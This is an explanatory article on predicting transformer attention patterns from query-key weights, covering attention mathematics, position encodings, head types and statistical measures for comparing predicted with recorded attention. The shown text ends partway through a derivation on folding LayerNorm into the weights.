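# Can a transformer's weights predict the attention patterns it shows when it runs?

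## What does it mean to predict attention from weights?

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of short pieces and, in a language model, predicts the next piece. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Their distinguishing part is attention, an operation that moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. For each text, the model computes how much information every position takes from each earlier one, and researchers studying how a model works often begin by recording these amounts. But the rule for computing them is in the model's weights, which are numbers fixed during training. It should therefore be possible, at least in part, to predict from the weights where the model will attend, and then check the prediction on real text.

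Predicting attention from weights is useful because a fact about the weights holds for any text, not just the texts on which somebody ran the model and recorded its attention. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into source code, and most of the vocabulary below comes from that paper.

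### From tokens to attention scores

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An embedding table gives each token in the vocabulary a vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original transformer for translation, and the base version used vectors of 512 numbers. Each position in the text has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result, so halfway through the model it is the sum of the embedding and the results of all earlier layers.

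An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. Each head has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K. Write xᵢ for the vector at position i, the position that is looking, and xⱼ for the vector at position j, which it may look at. The head computes a query from the first and a key from the second, and their dot product is the attention score:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kⱼ = W_K xⱼ,  score(i, j) = qᵢᵀ kⱼ

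Two more steps turn scores into an attention pattern. The causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that a position can draw only on itself and on what came before. The softmax then exponentiates the remaining scores and divides each by their total:

A(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k)), with k running from 1 to i

For each query, the resulting attention weights are positive and sum to one. Vaswani and colleagues also divided the scores by the square root of the query's length, because they suspected that large dot products would push the softmax into a region where training makes little progress. Queries in their model had 64 numbers, so the divisor was 8. The divisor affects how sharp a pattern is but not which key gets the largest weight, and the formulas here omit it.

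Substituting the first line into the score gives the expression on which everything else rests:

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ, where M = W_Qᵀ W_K

M is the QK matrix, which is the same for every text. The vectors xᵢ and xⱼ depend on the tokens at the two positions and, above the first layer, on what earlier layers have added based on the rest of the text. A static prediction takes M from the weights and uses a stand-in for the two vectors, such as bare token embeddings. The formula is exact, so any error in the score comes from the stand-in. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, rebuilt the scores of models with learned position embeddings from M and matched the models' own scores to within 0.0001.

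M need not be symmetric, so a head can give a pair of tokens a high score in one order but not the other. With 512-number vectors and 64-number queries, M is a 512 by 512 matrix, but its scores depend on at most 64 independent directions on each side.

Most real models also normalise the residual vector before it reaches the heads, and many add constant vectors, called biases, to the queries and keys. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) works through both for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Most of the normalisation is a fixed linear map, which M can absorb. The rest is a division by the spread of the numbers in the vector, which differs from position to position. The key bias has no effect on attention, because it adds the same amount to every score for a given query, and adding a constant to all its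 inputs leaves the softmax unchanged. The query bias adds a term that depends only on the key position, so certain tokens get higher scores whatever the query is.

Adding a constant to all of a query's scores doesn't change the softmax's output, so only the differences among a single query's scores matter. If a key scores 5 with one query and 3 with another, those two scores alone don't show which query attends to it more. Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to put different queries on a common scale.

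### Why M, and not the query and key matrices

A model's behaviour does not determine W_Q and W_K separately, which limits what we can learn from either matrix alone, such as which directions of the residual stream W_Q weights most heavily. If we multiply every entry of W_Q by ten and divide every entry of W_K by ten, the queries become ten times as long and the keys a tenth as long, but every attention score stays the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes this for any positive factor, chosen separately for each head. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives a more general version, in which transforming the queries by any invertible matrix A and the keys by the inverse transpose of A also leaves every score unchanged.

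(A qᵢ)ᵀ (A⁻ᵀ kⱼ) = qᵢᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ kⱼ = qᵢᵀ kⱼ

Two models could thus behave identically on every text but have completely different query matrices. A number computed from W_Q alone may reflect only how training happened to split M between the query and key matrices, while M itself is the same for every such split. Li checked this numerically by applying random invertible matrices to a head's weights. M and its eigenvalues stayed the same to about fourteen decimal places, but the lengths of the columns in the raw matrices changed.

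### Where a head looks and what it writes

Scores settle only where information comes from. A head has two further matrices, W_V and W_O, which fix what it passes on, and their product W_O W_V is the OV matrix. The head adds this to the residual stream at position i:

Σⱼ A(i, j) W_O W_V xⱼ

Elhage and colleagues treat the two halves of an attention head separately. The QK matrix governs how much position i takes from position j, and the OV matrix governs what it takes. To justify the separation, they imagine running an attention-only model once, saving its attention patterns, and running it again with those patterns held fixed. The output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, so all the nonlinearity comes from computing the patterns. We therefore cannot tell from M alone whether a head matters to the output, since a head might attend exactly as predicted and write almost nothing.

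Their cleanest results came from models with a single attention layer and no MLP layers (the parts of an ordinary transformer that process each position on its own). In such a model, no earlier layer has written to the residual stream when the heads read it. Leaving position aside, xᵢ and xⱼ are just token embeddings, and the score for a query token s and a key token t is eₛᵀ M eₜ, which depends only on the two tokens. One can therefore compute it for every pair and write out the head's attention scores as a table. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a table with 2.5 billion entries. The OV matrix yields a second table of the same size, listing how attending to a given token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token.

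Together, the two tables describe patterns of three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues named skip-trigrams. Each consists of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that the head makes more likely. Many of these patterns copy earlier text. For example, "Ralph" with a space before it is a single token in their vocabulary, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". When the current token is "R", some heads attend back to " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph". The tables also showed mistakes that heads make. A head that uses an earlier "keep" to promote both "in mind" and "at bay" must also promote "in bay" and "at mind", because one table determines where the head looks and the other independently determines what it writes.

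Such a table doesn't fully describe the head, for two reasons. First, it fixes scores, but the pattern depends on every key in the text, so a token with a high score can still get little weight if another token has a higher one. Second, a large entry may do nothing useful, because some large entries are by-products of squeezing a big table through a small matrix. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, 2026) returns to one-layer models, this time with an MLP layer, and rewrites a model of 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct weights linking tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. That weight bypasses attention, but the paper reports that size and usefulness are just as loosely related among the QK weights.

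### A two-dimensional example

An example with a two-token vocabulary shows what changes when a head is above the first layer. Let the token embeddings be a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and let M be zero except for a 2 in the first row and second column. Then the score for a attending to b is aᵀ M b = 2, and the other three pairs, including b attending to a, score 0.

If the text is "a b a" and the last token is the query, it can attend to all three positions. Token embeddings predict scores of 0, 2 and 0. Exponentiating gives 1, 7.39 and 1, and dividing by their total of 9.39 gives a pattern of about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, so the head should attend mostly to the b.

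Now suppose an earlier layer has added b to the third position, perhaps because a head there copied it from the second. The vector at the third position changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), and its score as a key becomes 2. The same position also supplies the query, but the added b has no effect there because the second row of M is all zeros. The real scores are 0, 2 and 2, and the attention pattern is 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47.

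The matrix was correct, but the prediction failed because the token "a" no longer described what the third position contained. The middle position's weight also fell from 0.79 to 0.47, though its own score didn't change, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores of all the keys. In a trained model, earlier layers write to every position, and some heads depend on what they write. Elhage and colleagues call it composition when one head's output feeds another's queries, keys or values.

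### How position enters

The formula xᵢᵀ M xⱼ has no term for word order. If the vectors are only token embeddings, a head gives the same score to the token just before the query and to the same token a hundred places back. Transformers add position information in three main ways, and the choice affects what one can read from the weights.

The oldest is to add a position vector pᵢ to the token embedding at the bottom of the model. Vaswani and colleagues used fixed sine and cosine waves for these vectors and found that learned ones performed nearly identically. GPT-2 uses learned ones, called learned absolute embeddings. In the first layer the score then expands into four parts (leaving out normalisation and biases):

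(eᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ M (eⱼ + pⱼ) = eᵢᵀ M eⱼ + eᵢᵀ M pⱼ + pᵢᵀ M eⱼ + pᵢᵀ M pⱼ

The first part is the token table again, and the last is a table of positions against positions. All four can be computed directly from the weights. A head can learn to attend a set distance back even though each position has its own, seemingly unrelated vector. Elhage and colleagues explain that if the vectors are waves, or training makes them wave-like, then moving along by a fixed number of places is the same as a rotation, and M can contain that rotation.

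ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, does without position vectors. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, subtract from each score a penalty equal to the distance between query and key times a slope m:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ − m (i − j)

The designers set a different slope for each head before training and never adjust it. With eight heads, the slopes run 1/2, 1/4, and so on down to 1/256. At slope 1/2, the score of a key ten places back drops by 5, which cuts its share of attention by a factor of about 150 relative to an equal match at the query's own position. At slope 1/256, the score drops by only 0.04, so the share barely changes. We can calculate this part of the score exactly without looking at any learned weight.

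The third scheme is rotary position encoding, or RoPE, from Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*. It groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the position. Some pairs turn quickly from one position to the next and others very slowly. Rotating a query and a key by the same angle leaves their dot product alone, so only the difference between their positions survives:

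score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ R(j − i) W_K xⱼ

Here R is the rotation for the given offset. A RoPE head therefore has a separate QK matrix for every distance, and M is only the one for distance zero. Fewer changes to the weights now leave the attention scores the same. Scaling the queries up and the keys down to match still does, but inserting an arbitrary invertible matrix generally doesn't, because it doesn't commute with the rotations. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), the queries and keys can still be rotated and rescaled within each plane.

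RoPE is the most important of the three to examine because it is so widely used. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a core component of modern transformers for language, vision and 3D data. Interpretability research has relied heavily on GPT-2, which handles position differently. Li's comparison is useful because it also covers models that use ALiBi or RoPE. It includes seven models: three with learned absolute embeddings (GPT-2 small, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B), one with ALiBi (BLOOM-1b1), two that apply RoPE to a quarter of each head's dimensions (Pythia-410m and 1.4B) and one that applies it to all of them (Llama-3-8B).

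### Kinds of head

Researchers usually classify heads by their recorded attention, the patterns saved while the model processes text. A previous-token head attends mainly to the position just before the query. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", an induction head at the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally", which makes "Sally" a likely next word.

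Elhage and colleagues found both kinds in a two-layer model, where the induction heads relied on a previous-token head in the layer below. They tested the induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the right places.

When an induction head finds no earlier occurrence of the current token, it attends to the first token of the text. A position that collects attention regardless of its content is called an attention sink. Value vectors at sinks tend to be small, so a head can put most of its attention there and move very little information. Elhage and colleagues therefore preferred to display patterns with each attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector.

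### Four things one can try to predict

The most literal thing to predict is the score for a token pair. M and the embeddings give a number for any query token and key token, which one can compare with the scores or the attention in a real run. Kamoda and colleagues used these numbers to rank the whole vocabulary as key tokens for the query token "iens" in GPT-2's first layer. In two of the heads, the top-ranked key token was " sap", which comes before "iens" in " sapiens".

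A profile over distance is a measure of how much a head favours the key one, two or fifty places back, on average or for a typical query, regardless of the tokens at those positions. ALiBi's slopes supply part of this profile by design. With learned position vectors, the profile comes from the position terms in the expansion, and with RoPE it comes from tracking how the score changes with the rotation.

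Predicting a head's type is coarser still. The prediction is a label or a single number for the whole head, such as how strongly it will behave as a previous-token head. Li computes summary numbers from M, including the share of the matrix that is antisymmetric (the part whose contribution changes sign when query and key swap places), and tests whether they correspond to how heads behave on text. This kind of prediction could succeed even where token-pair scores fail, because it doesn't have to get any individual attention pattern right.

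The last target is an interaction between features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors, found by a learned dictionary, that tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as "first name" or "correct answer". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write the vectors at the query and key positions as sums of features, plus a bias and a leftover error. The score then splits into one term for each pair of features:

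score(i, j) = Σ (strength of f at i) × (strength of g at j) × (v_fᵀ M v_g) + bias and error terms

where v_f and v_g are the directions of features f and g. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) pursues a similar aim by finding subspaces of a head's query-key space that carry particular features, and it also measures how much of the score they leave unexplained. Features address the difficulty in the two-dimensional example, because they describe what a position contains after earlier layers have written to it and not merely which token stands there. But they are only partly static. Once the dictionary exists, v_fᵀ M v_g is a fixed number that one can look up for any pair of features. Learning the dictionary takes vectors from many runs of the model, though, and the strengths of the features at i and j come from running it on the text in question.

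## How is agreement between predicted and recorded attention measured?

For one query, a static prediction is a list of numbers with one entry per key, and the recorded attention is another list of the same length. Researchers compare the two lists using several measures, which can give sharply different results for the same pair. Some measures test whether both lists rank the keys in the same order, while others test whether the predicted amount of attention for each key matches the recorded amount.

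### Comparing the order of the keys

Spearman's rho replaces each number with its rank. If dₖ is the difference between the predicted and recorded rank of key k, and the n keys have no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dₖ² / (n(n² − 1))

Rho is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Kendall's tau looks at pairs of keys. A pair is concordant if both lists put its members in the same order and discordant if they don't. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

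τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau is easier to interpret because, without ties, a tau of 0.9 means that 95% of pairs are in the same order, as *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) points out. Rho squares the rank differences, so a key that is far out of place lowers rho disproportionately. Within one row of an attention pattern, both measures are the same for scores as for attention weights, because the softmax preserves the order.

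AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires a yes-or-no label for each key. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" key has a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen "no" key, so guessing gives 0.5. Kamoda and colleagues use a version weighted by word-pair counts to test whether a head's token scores are higher for tokens that often come just before the query token in web text. This compares the scores with a corpus statistic rather than recorded attention, so a high value shows that the weights encode common word pairs, but the head may still attend to other tokens when the model runs.

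Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked keys that the predicted and recorded lists have in common. It ignores the order within the top k and all keys ranked below it. Some papers report the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared keys divided by the number of distinct keys across both lists. If two top-ten lists share eight keys, the overlap is 0.8 but the Jaccard index is 8/12, or 0.67.

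### Comparing the amounts

Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of values are to a straight line. For lists a and b with means ā and b̄,

r = Σ (aₖ − ā)(bₖ − b̄) / √( Σ (aₖ − ā)² · Σ (bₖ − b̄)² )

The correlation coefficient r doesn't depend on the scale or shift of the scores. If every predicted score is half the real score, r is still 1, although the softmax of the predicted scores is much flatter than the real pattern.

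The remaining measures require both lists to be attention patterns that sum to one. Write P for the recorded pattern, Q for the predicted one and B for their average:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ Pₖ log(Pₖ / Qₖ)

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖B) + ½ KL(Q‖B)

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|

Total variation (TV) is the share of attention that would have to move to turn one pattern into the other. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence heavily penalises a prediction that gives almost no weight to a key that gets substantial attention, and its value depends on which pattern comes first. *LOOKAT* (2026), which tests a compressed form of attention, puts the original pattern first and also reports Spearman's rho. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) studies patterns cut down to their k largest entries. It puts the cut-down pattern first because the dropped keys have zero weight, which would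 make the divergence infinite in the other order. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is the same in either order and always finite, with a maximum of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), or 1 if the logarithms are in base 2.

Spearman's rho can be high even when the predicted attention pattern is far from the real one. Suppose the weights predict scores of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for five keys, and the real scores are 4, 9, 2, 1 and 0. Only the first two keys swap ranks, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. But after softmax, the predicted scores give the second key 0.23 of the attention, while the real scores give it 0.99.

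| Measure | What it compares | Full agreement | This example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spearman's rho | order | 1 | 0.90 |
| Kendall's tau | order | 1 | 0.80 |
| AUROC (real top key against the rest) | order | 1 | 0.75 |
| Top-1 overlap | membership of the top k | 1 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | membership of the top k | 1 | 1 |
| Pearson, on scores | amounts, ignoring scale and shift | 1 | 0.71 |
| Pearson, on attention weights | amounts, ignoring scale and shift | 1 | 0.08 |
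| KL(P‖Q) | amounts | 0 | 1.40 |
| Jensen–Shannon | amounts | 0 | 0.37 |
| Total variation | amounts | 0 | 0.76 |

Pearson falls from 0.71 to 0.08 because exponentiating turns an error of 6 in one score into a factor of about 400. Conversely, if a head puts 0.95 of its attention on one key and spreads the rest over 500 others, a prediction that gets the main key right but shuffles the weights on the others has a rho near zero and a total variation of at most about 0.05.

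Top-k overlap can miss large differences too. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) replaces the scores of selected heads with a trained, simplified version and checks it on held-out prompts. On one dataset, the approximations of a Llama head and a Gemma head had nearly the same top-3 overlap with the original heads, 75.2% and 75.0%. The paper also reports regret, which is the original head's attention to the key it attends to most minus its attention to the key the approximation ranks first. Regret was more than ten times as high for the Gemma head (0.068) as for the Llama head (0.006).

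### Three calculations called correlation

A within-row comparison compares each query's predicted and recorded values over the keys it can attend to, then averages the results over queries. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) compares heads from different models this way, using Pearson correlation and Jensen–Shannon divergence for each word's attention. This design suits the softmax best, since only differences within a row affect the pattern. However, Spearman's rho can take only a few values on short rows. With three keys and no ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

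A pooled comparison treats every cell of the pattern as a data point. *SlimKV* (2026), a paper on shrinking the memory that attention needs, flattens two averaged attention maps into long lists and computes one Pearson correlation between them. Every row sums to one, so cells in short rows are larger on average than cells in long rows, whatever the pattern, and this can inflate the correlation. Suppose the query at position 2 has predicted weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and recorded weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The query at position 4 has predicted weights of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, and recorded weights in the reverse order. The correlation within each row is −1, but the pooled correlation over the six cells is +0.58.

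*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compares model attention with how long people look at each word. It reports rank correlations at both sentence and token level, to separate the effect of sentence length from the importance of individual words.

An across-head comparison computes one number from each head's weights and another from its recorded attention, then correlates the two across heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the correlation has 144 data points however much text the researcher runs. Li uses this design to test summary numbers computed from M. The correlation shows whether heads with a higher predicted number tend to have more of some behaviour, but not whether any individual attention pattern is predicted correctly. For example, if the predictions correctly order three heads by how much they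 attend to the previous token, rho is 1 even if the highest-ranked head gives that token only a tenth of its attention.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) uses pairs of heads instead, comparing a distance between the two heads' weights with the similarity of their attention scores over 256 sentences. Counting pairs makes the sample look larger than it is, because 144 heads form 10,296 pairs but each head appears in 143 of them.

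### When both lists follow distance

Many heads attend more to nearby keys, and many predictions also score nearby keys higher, so the two can agree even if the prediction captures nothing about the tokens themselves. For example, suppose six keys at distances 1 to 6 from the query have predicted ranks 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and recorded ranks 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 6, where rank 1 is the highest score. The squared differences sum to 18, so Spearman's rho is 1 − 108/210 = 0.49, which looks like moderate success.

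Distance alone, however, correlates at 0.83 with the predicted ranks and at 0.89 with the recorded ones. A partial correlation removes its contribution. With x for the prediction, y for the recorded attention and z for distance,

ρ(x, y | z) = (ρ_xy − ρ_xz ρ_yz) / √( (1 − ρ_xz²)(1 − ρ_yz²) )

= (0.4857 − 0.8286 × 0.8857) / √(0.3135 × 0.2155) ≈ −0.95

If the two lists had only distance in common, we would expect a correlation of about 0.73, the product of their correlations with distance (0.83 and 0.89). The observed correlation is much lower, at 0.49. At distances 2 to 5, whenever the prediction ranks a key higher than distance alone would, the recorded attention ranks it lower.

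One can also fit a straight line to each list against the control, subtract it, and correlate the residuals. For Pearson correlations this gives the same answer as the formula, but for rank correlations the answer depends on when one ranks the values. Li tested whether a number computed from M in Llama-3-8B still tracked previous-token behaviour after several controls. Ranking only the residuals gave a correlation of +0.006, indistinguishable from zero, but using ranks throughout gave +0.075 (p = 0.016).

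Partial correlation removes only a linear effect of distance, or a steadily rising or falling one if it uses ranks. If a head's preference rises and falls repeatedly with distance, some of that effect would remain. Comparing keys at the same distance avoids this problem. For example, one can take all the keys seven places back, split them by whether the weights predict a high or low score for the tokens, and check which group gets more recorded attention. Each query has only one key at each distance, so the matched keys must come from different queries. Scores from different queries have no common scale, so it helps to subtract each query's average score first.

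Controlling for distance is not appropriate when the prediction is about distance itself, such as a head's average attention distance, because it would remove the effect being tested.

### Sinks, masked cells and ties

An attention sink can largely determine how good a prediction looks. Many models put a special marker at the start of every text, and *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a finding that this marker receives almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3 405B. Suppose a row has ten keys, and the predicted and recorded patterns both give the sink 0.8. The prediction puts the remaining 0.2 on one ordinary key, and the model puts it on another. Pearson correlation is 0.93 and total variation is only 0.2, even though the prediction put all the remaining attention on the wrong key. A prediction that ranks all the ordinary keys correctly but misses the sink will have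 a very large total variation.

It is therefore best to report the sink separately and compare the attention weights on the other keys after rescaling them to sum to one. The rescaled weights are exactly what the softmax would give without the sink. They need some care when the sink takes 0.99 of the attention, because they then describe how the head divides the remaining 0.01.

Dropping the first position doesn't always remove the sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swaps the opening marker with the token at position 16. A sink then appears at position 16, but in Llama-2-7b the sink measure at the first position only falls from 0.93 to 0.92. Training seems to matter, as *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) finds that a model that always saw the marker first in training loses its sink when the marker is missing. In a model trained without the marker, the sink forms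 at whatever token comes first.

Sinks can also distort a distance profile. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) measured attention at fixed distances in 512-token texts but left out distance 100 because the sink at the start of the text created a false effect there.

Masked cells inflate the measured agreement because both the predicted and the recorded patterns have zeros there. In a pattern for a long text, nearly half the cells are masked because they represent later positions, which the query can't attend to. In the pooled example above, counting the two masked cells in the shorter row raises the correlation from 0.58 to 0.84. *SlimKV* restricts all its measures to the unmasked cells for this reason. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) similarly computes rank correlations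 only over learned features with non-zero scores.

Ties among visible keys need a stated rule. The tau-b variant of Kendall's measure corrects for them, and Spearman's rho usually gives tied items their average rank. A top-k list has to break ties, and if both lists break them the same way, the rule itself produces overlap. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the ten heads that mattered most in an ordinary model and in one with 75% of its weights set to zero. Many heads had equal scores. Breaking ties by head number gave a Jaccard index of 0.666, but breaking them at random gave 0.028. Another scoring method that produced no ties at the cut-off gave 0.006, about the same as picking heads at random.

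### Baselines, held-out text and error bars

We can't tell whether an agreement score is high without knowing what a useless prediction would score. When Sheng and Fu extracted the important connections twice from the same model, the two sets had a Jaccard index of 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 for random sets of the same size.

A natural baseline is to repeat the comparison with random weights in place of the trained M. Many summary numbers can be well above zero even for random matrices, so a high value alone may not show that the trained weights predict attention. Using the M of another head from the same model is a stricter test, because it keeps whatever trained heads have in common.

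A head's average attention pattern is also a useful baseline. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) looks for heads that a fixed pattern could replace. For each head, it averages the attention over a set of texts and computes the KL divergence of each recorded row from that average. If the divergence is small, the head attends in nearly the same way whatever the text, and a prediction that ignores the tokens will do well. The average comes from recorded attention, so it isn't a static prediction, but a token-pair prediction should at least beat it.

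The same paper calibrates on one set of texts and reports results on another. A prediction that used only weights would not need this separation, because nothing was fitted to the texts. But researchers often use recorded attention to make choices, such as which heads to display, what cut-off to use or how to rescale the scores. They should then test the prediction on fresh text.

Error bars on across-head correlations are often too narrow because the heads aren't independent. Heads in one layer read the same residual stream, and in Llama-3-8B groups of four heads share key weights. Li estimates that this dependence multiplies the variance of the correlations by 3.6 to 6.9, so 144 heads carry as much information as 20 to 40 independent ones. Li's remedy is a clustered bootstrap, which draws whole layers at random with replacement, recomputes the correlation each time and takes the spread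 of the results as the uncertainty.

Correcting for clustering can change a conclusion. One of Li's partial correlations for GPT-2 is −0.21, with a clustered 95% interval of −0.51 to +0.08. Treating the 144 heads as independent would give an interval of roughly −0.36 to −0.05, which excludes zero.

Rows from one text depend on each other too. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026) studies two heads on each of 30 prompts and resamples whole prompts, so that both heads' results for a prompt stay together. If the claim is about types of model, each model is one data point. Li compares three models that use RoPE with four that don't. There are 35 ways to choose three models out of seven, so even a perfect separation can't give a p-value below 1/35, or about 0.029.

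### The case against rank agreement

The best-known dispute over these measures is about whether attention explains a model's output, a related question. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if it does, attention weights should rank the input words much as other importance measures do. They compared attention with the gradient of the output with respect to each word, and with the change in the output when that word is removed. In recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence, Kendall's tau between attention and the gradients was mostly below 0.5, and it averaged 0.37 on film reviews. Other researchers then cited higher agreement of this kind as evidence that their own version of attention was more faithful to the model's reasoning.

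Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, object to judging explanations by how well they agree. They applied five established methods for scoring the importance of input words (LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two forms of SHAP) to two models on five datasets. The average tau between methods, excluding closely related pairs, was 0.43 for a recurrent network and only 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. Tau between attention and these methods was 0.18 for the recurrent network and 0.17 for DistilBERT. If agreement were the test of a good explanation, at most one of the five methods could be close to the truth for DistilBERT, and we would have no way to tell which one.

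Neely and colleagues also doubt that a single correct ranking of tokens exists. A ranking captures only a small part of what a model does, so several rankings may be equally faithful. In a film review, a few strongly worded tokens may determine the prediction, and the rest may have no correct order. If two words together make a contradiction, neither is clearly more important. They conclude that without a known correct answer, rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar. They recommend direct diagnostic tests instead, though they accept that agreement can show whether two methods are interchangeable.

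Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, reply that the low agreement comes mostly from using rank correlation. In their example, two methods score the seven words of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Both score "great" far above the rest, at 1.00 and 0.80, but they rank the other six words, all scored between 0.01 and 0.06, in opposite orders. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, is −0.43, while Pearson's r is 0.99. They also found higher agreement with Pearson's r on real data and recommend using it instead.

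This reply is right about the tail of the list, but it explains only part of the disagreement. In DistilBERT, the Pearson correlation between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients was still only 0.20 to 0.27. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) reports that Pearson and Spearman gave similar results to Kendall's tau. Pearson also has the opposite weakness, because a single large value can dominate it. The 0.99 comes almost entirely from one word, just as the 0.93 in the sink example came from one key.

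Jain and Wallace had already conceded that unimportant words add noise to tau. But they argued that this noise should lower the agreement between gradients and the effect of leaving words out as much as it lowers either measure's agreement with attention. Those two measures still agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

Jukić and colleagues also argue that low agreement is partly due to the model. They retrained their models with a penalty that keeps the internal vectors of different words from becoming too alike. For the recurrent network on a question-classification dataset, this raised the average tau between methods from 0.37 to 0.77, with little loss of accuracy. Agreement also depends on the task. In text summarisation, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.64 between attention and DeepLIFT. In the 2021 study by Neely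 and colleagues, the average tau between attention and any of the five methods was at most 0.32 on every dataset, though tau is usually somewhat lower than Spearman's rho for the same lists.

Agreement on the top-ranked items can also be informative. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) trained a network to predict maps of which source words matter for each translated word, and supplied such maps to a translation model. Across methods of making the maps, higher top-3 overlap between predicted and reference maps went with better translations, with rank correlations typically between 0.65 and 0.85. KL divergence over the full maps had only a weak and unstable relation to translation quality. The direct tests that Neely and colleagues prefer do not settle every dispute either, since *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation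 Faithfulness* (2026) shows that established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations differently.

The central objection doesn't apply to predicting attention from weights. Neely and colleagues make an exception for cases with a known correct ranking, and here the recorded attention provides that ranking, since it is what the weights are supposed to predict. Their point about unimportant items still applies, because a row with 500 keys may have 490 that get almost no attention, and rho will mostly measure the order of those. The central objection also applies if someone takes the agreement as evidence that a head matters to the model's output, since recorded attention is not a known correct answer to that question.

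## How well do weights predict attention in the first layer?

Weights predict attention best in the first layer, because no earlier layer has added to the residual stream. In GPT-2, the vector at each position is still a token embedding plus a position embedding, and the weights include tables of both. Given a text, one can look up the right rows and calculate every first-layer score and attention pattern exactly, apart from rounding, without running the model.

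Comparing that full prediction with recorded attention would therefore only check the arithmetic. It is more informative to drop part of the score, such as everything that depends on position, and see whether the rest still gives the right pattern. Another option is to score token pairs without a text and check whether the high-scoring pairs are ones that people actually write. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows far more pairs than any one text contains.

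Kamoda and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the 12 first-layer heads of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They were studying detokenization, in which a model combines the pieces of a word into a representation of the whole word. GPT-2 receives "sapiens" as two tokens, " sap" and "iens", and the usual hypothesis is that its early layers combine such pieces. That requires some head to attend from "iens" back to " sap".

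### Folding LayerNorm into the weights

GPT-2 normalises each vector before the heads read it, using an operation called LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / σ(x) + β, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry

Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix C = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where d is the length of the vector and 1 is a column of ones. Scaling by γ is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix Γ. The query is therefore

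q = W_Q LN(x) + b_Q = (W_Q Γ C) x/σ(x) + (W_Q β + b_Q)

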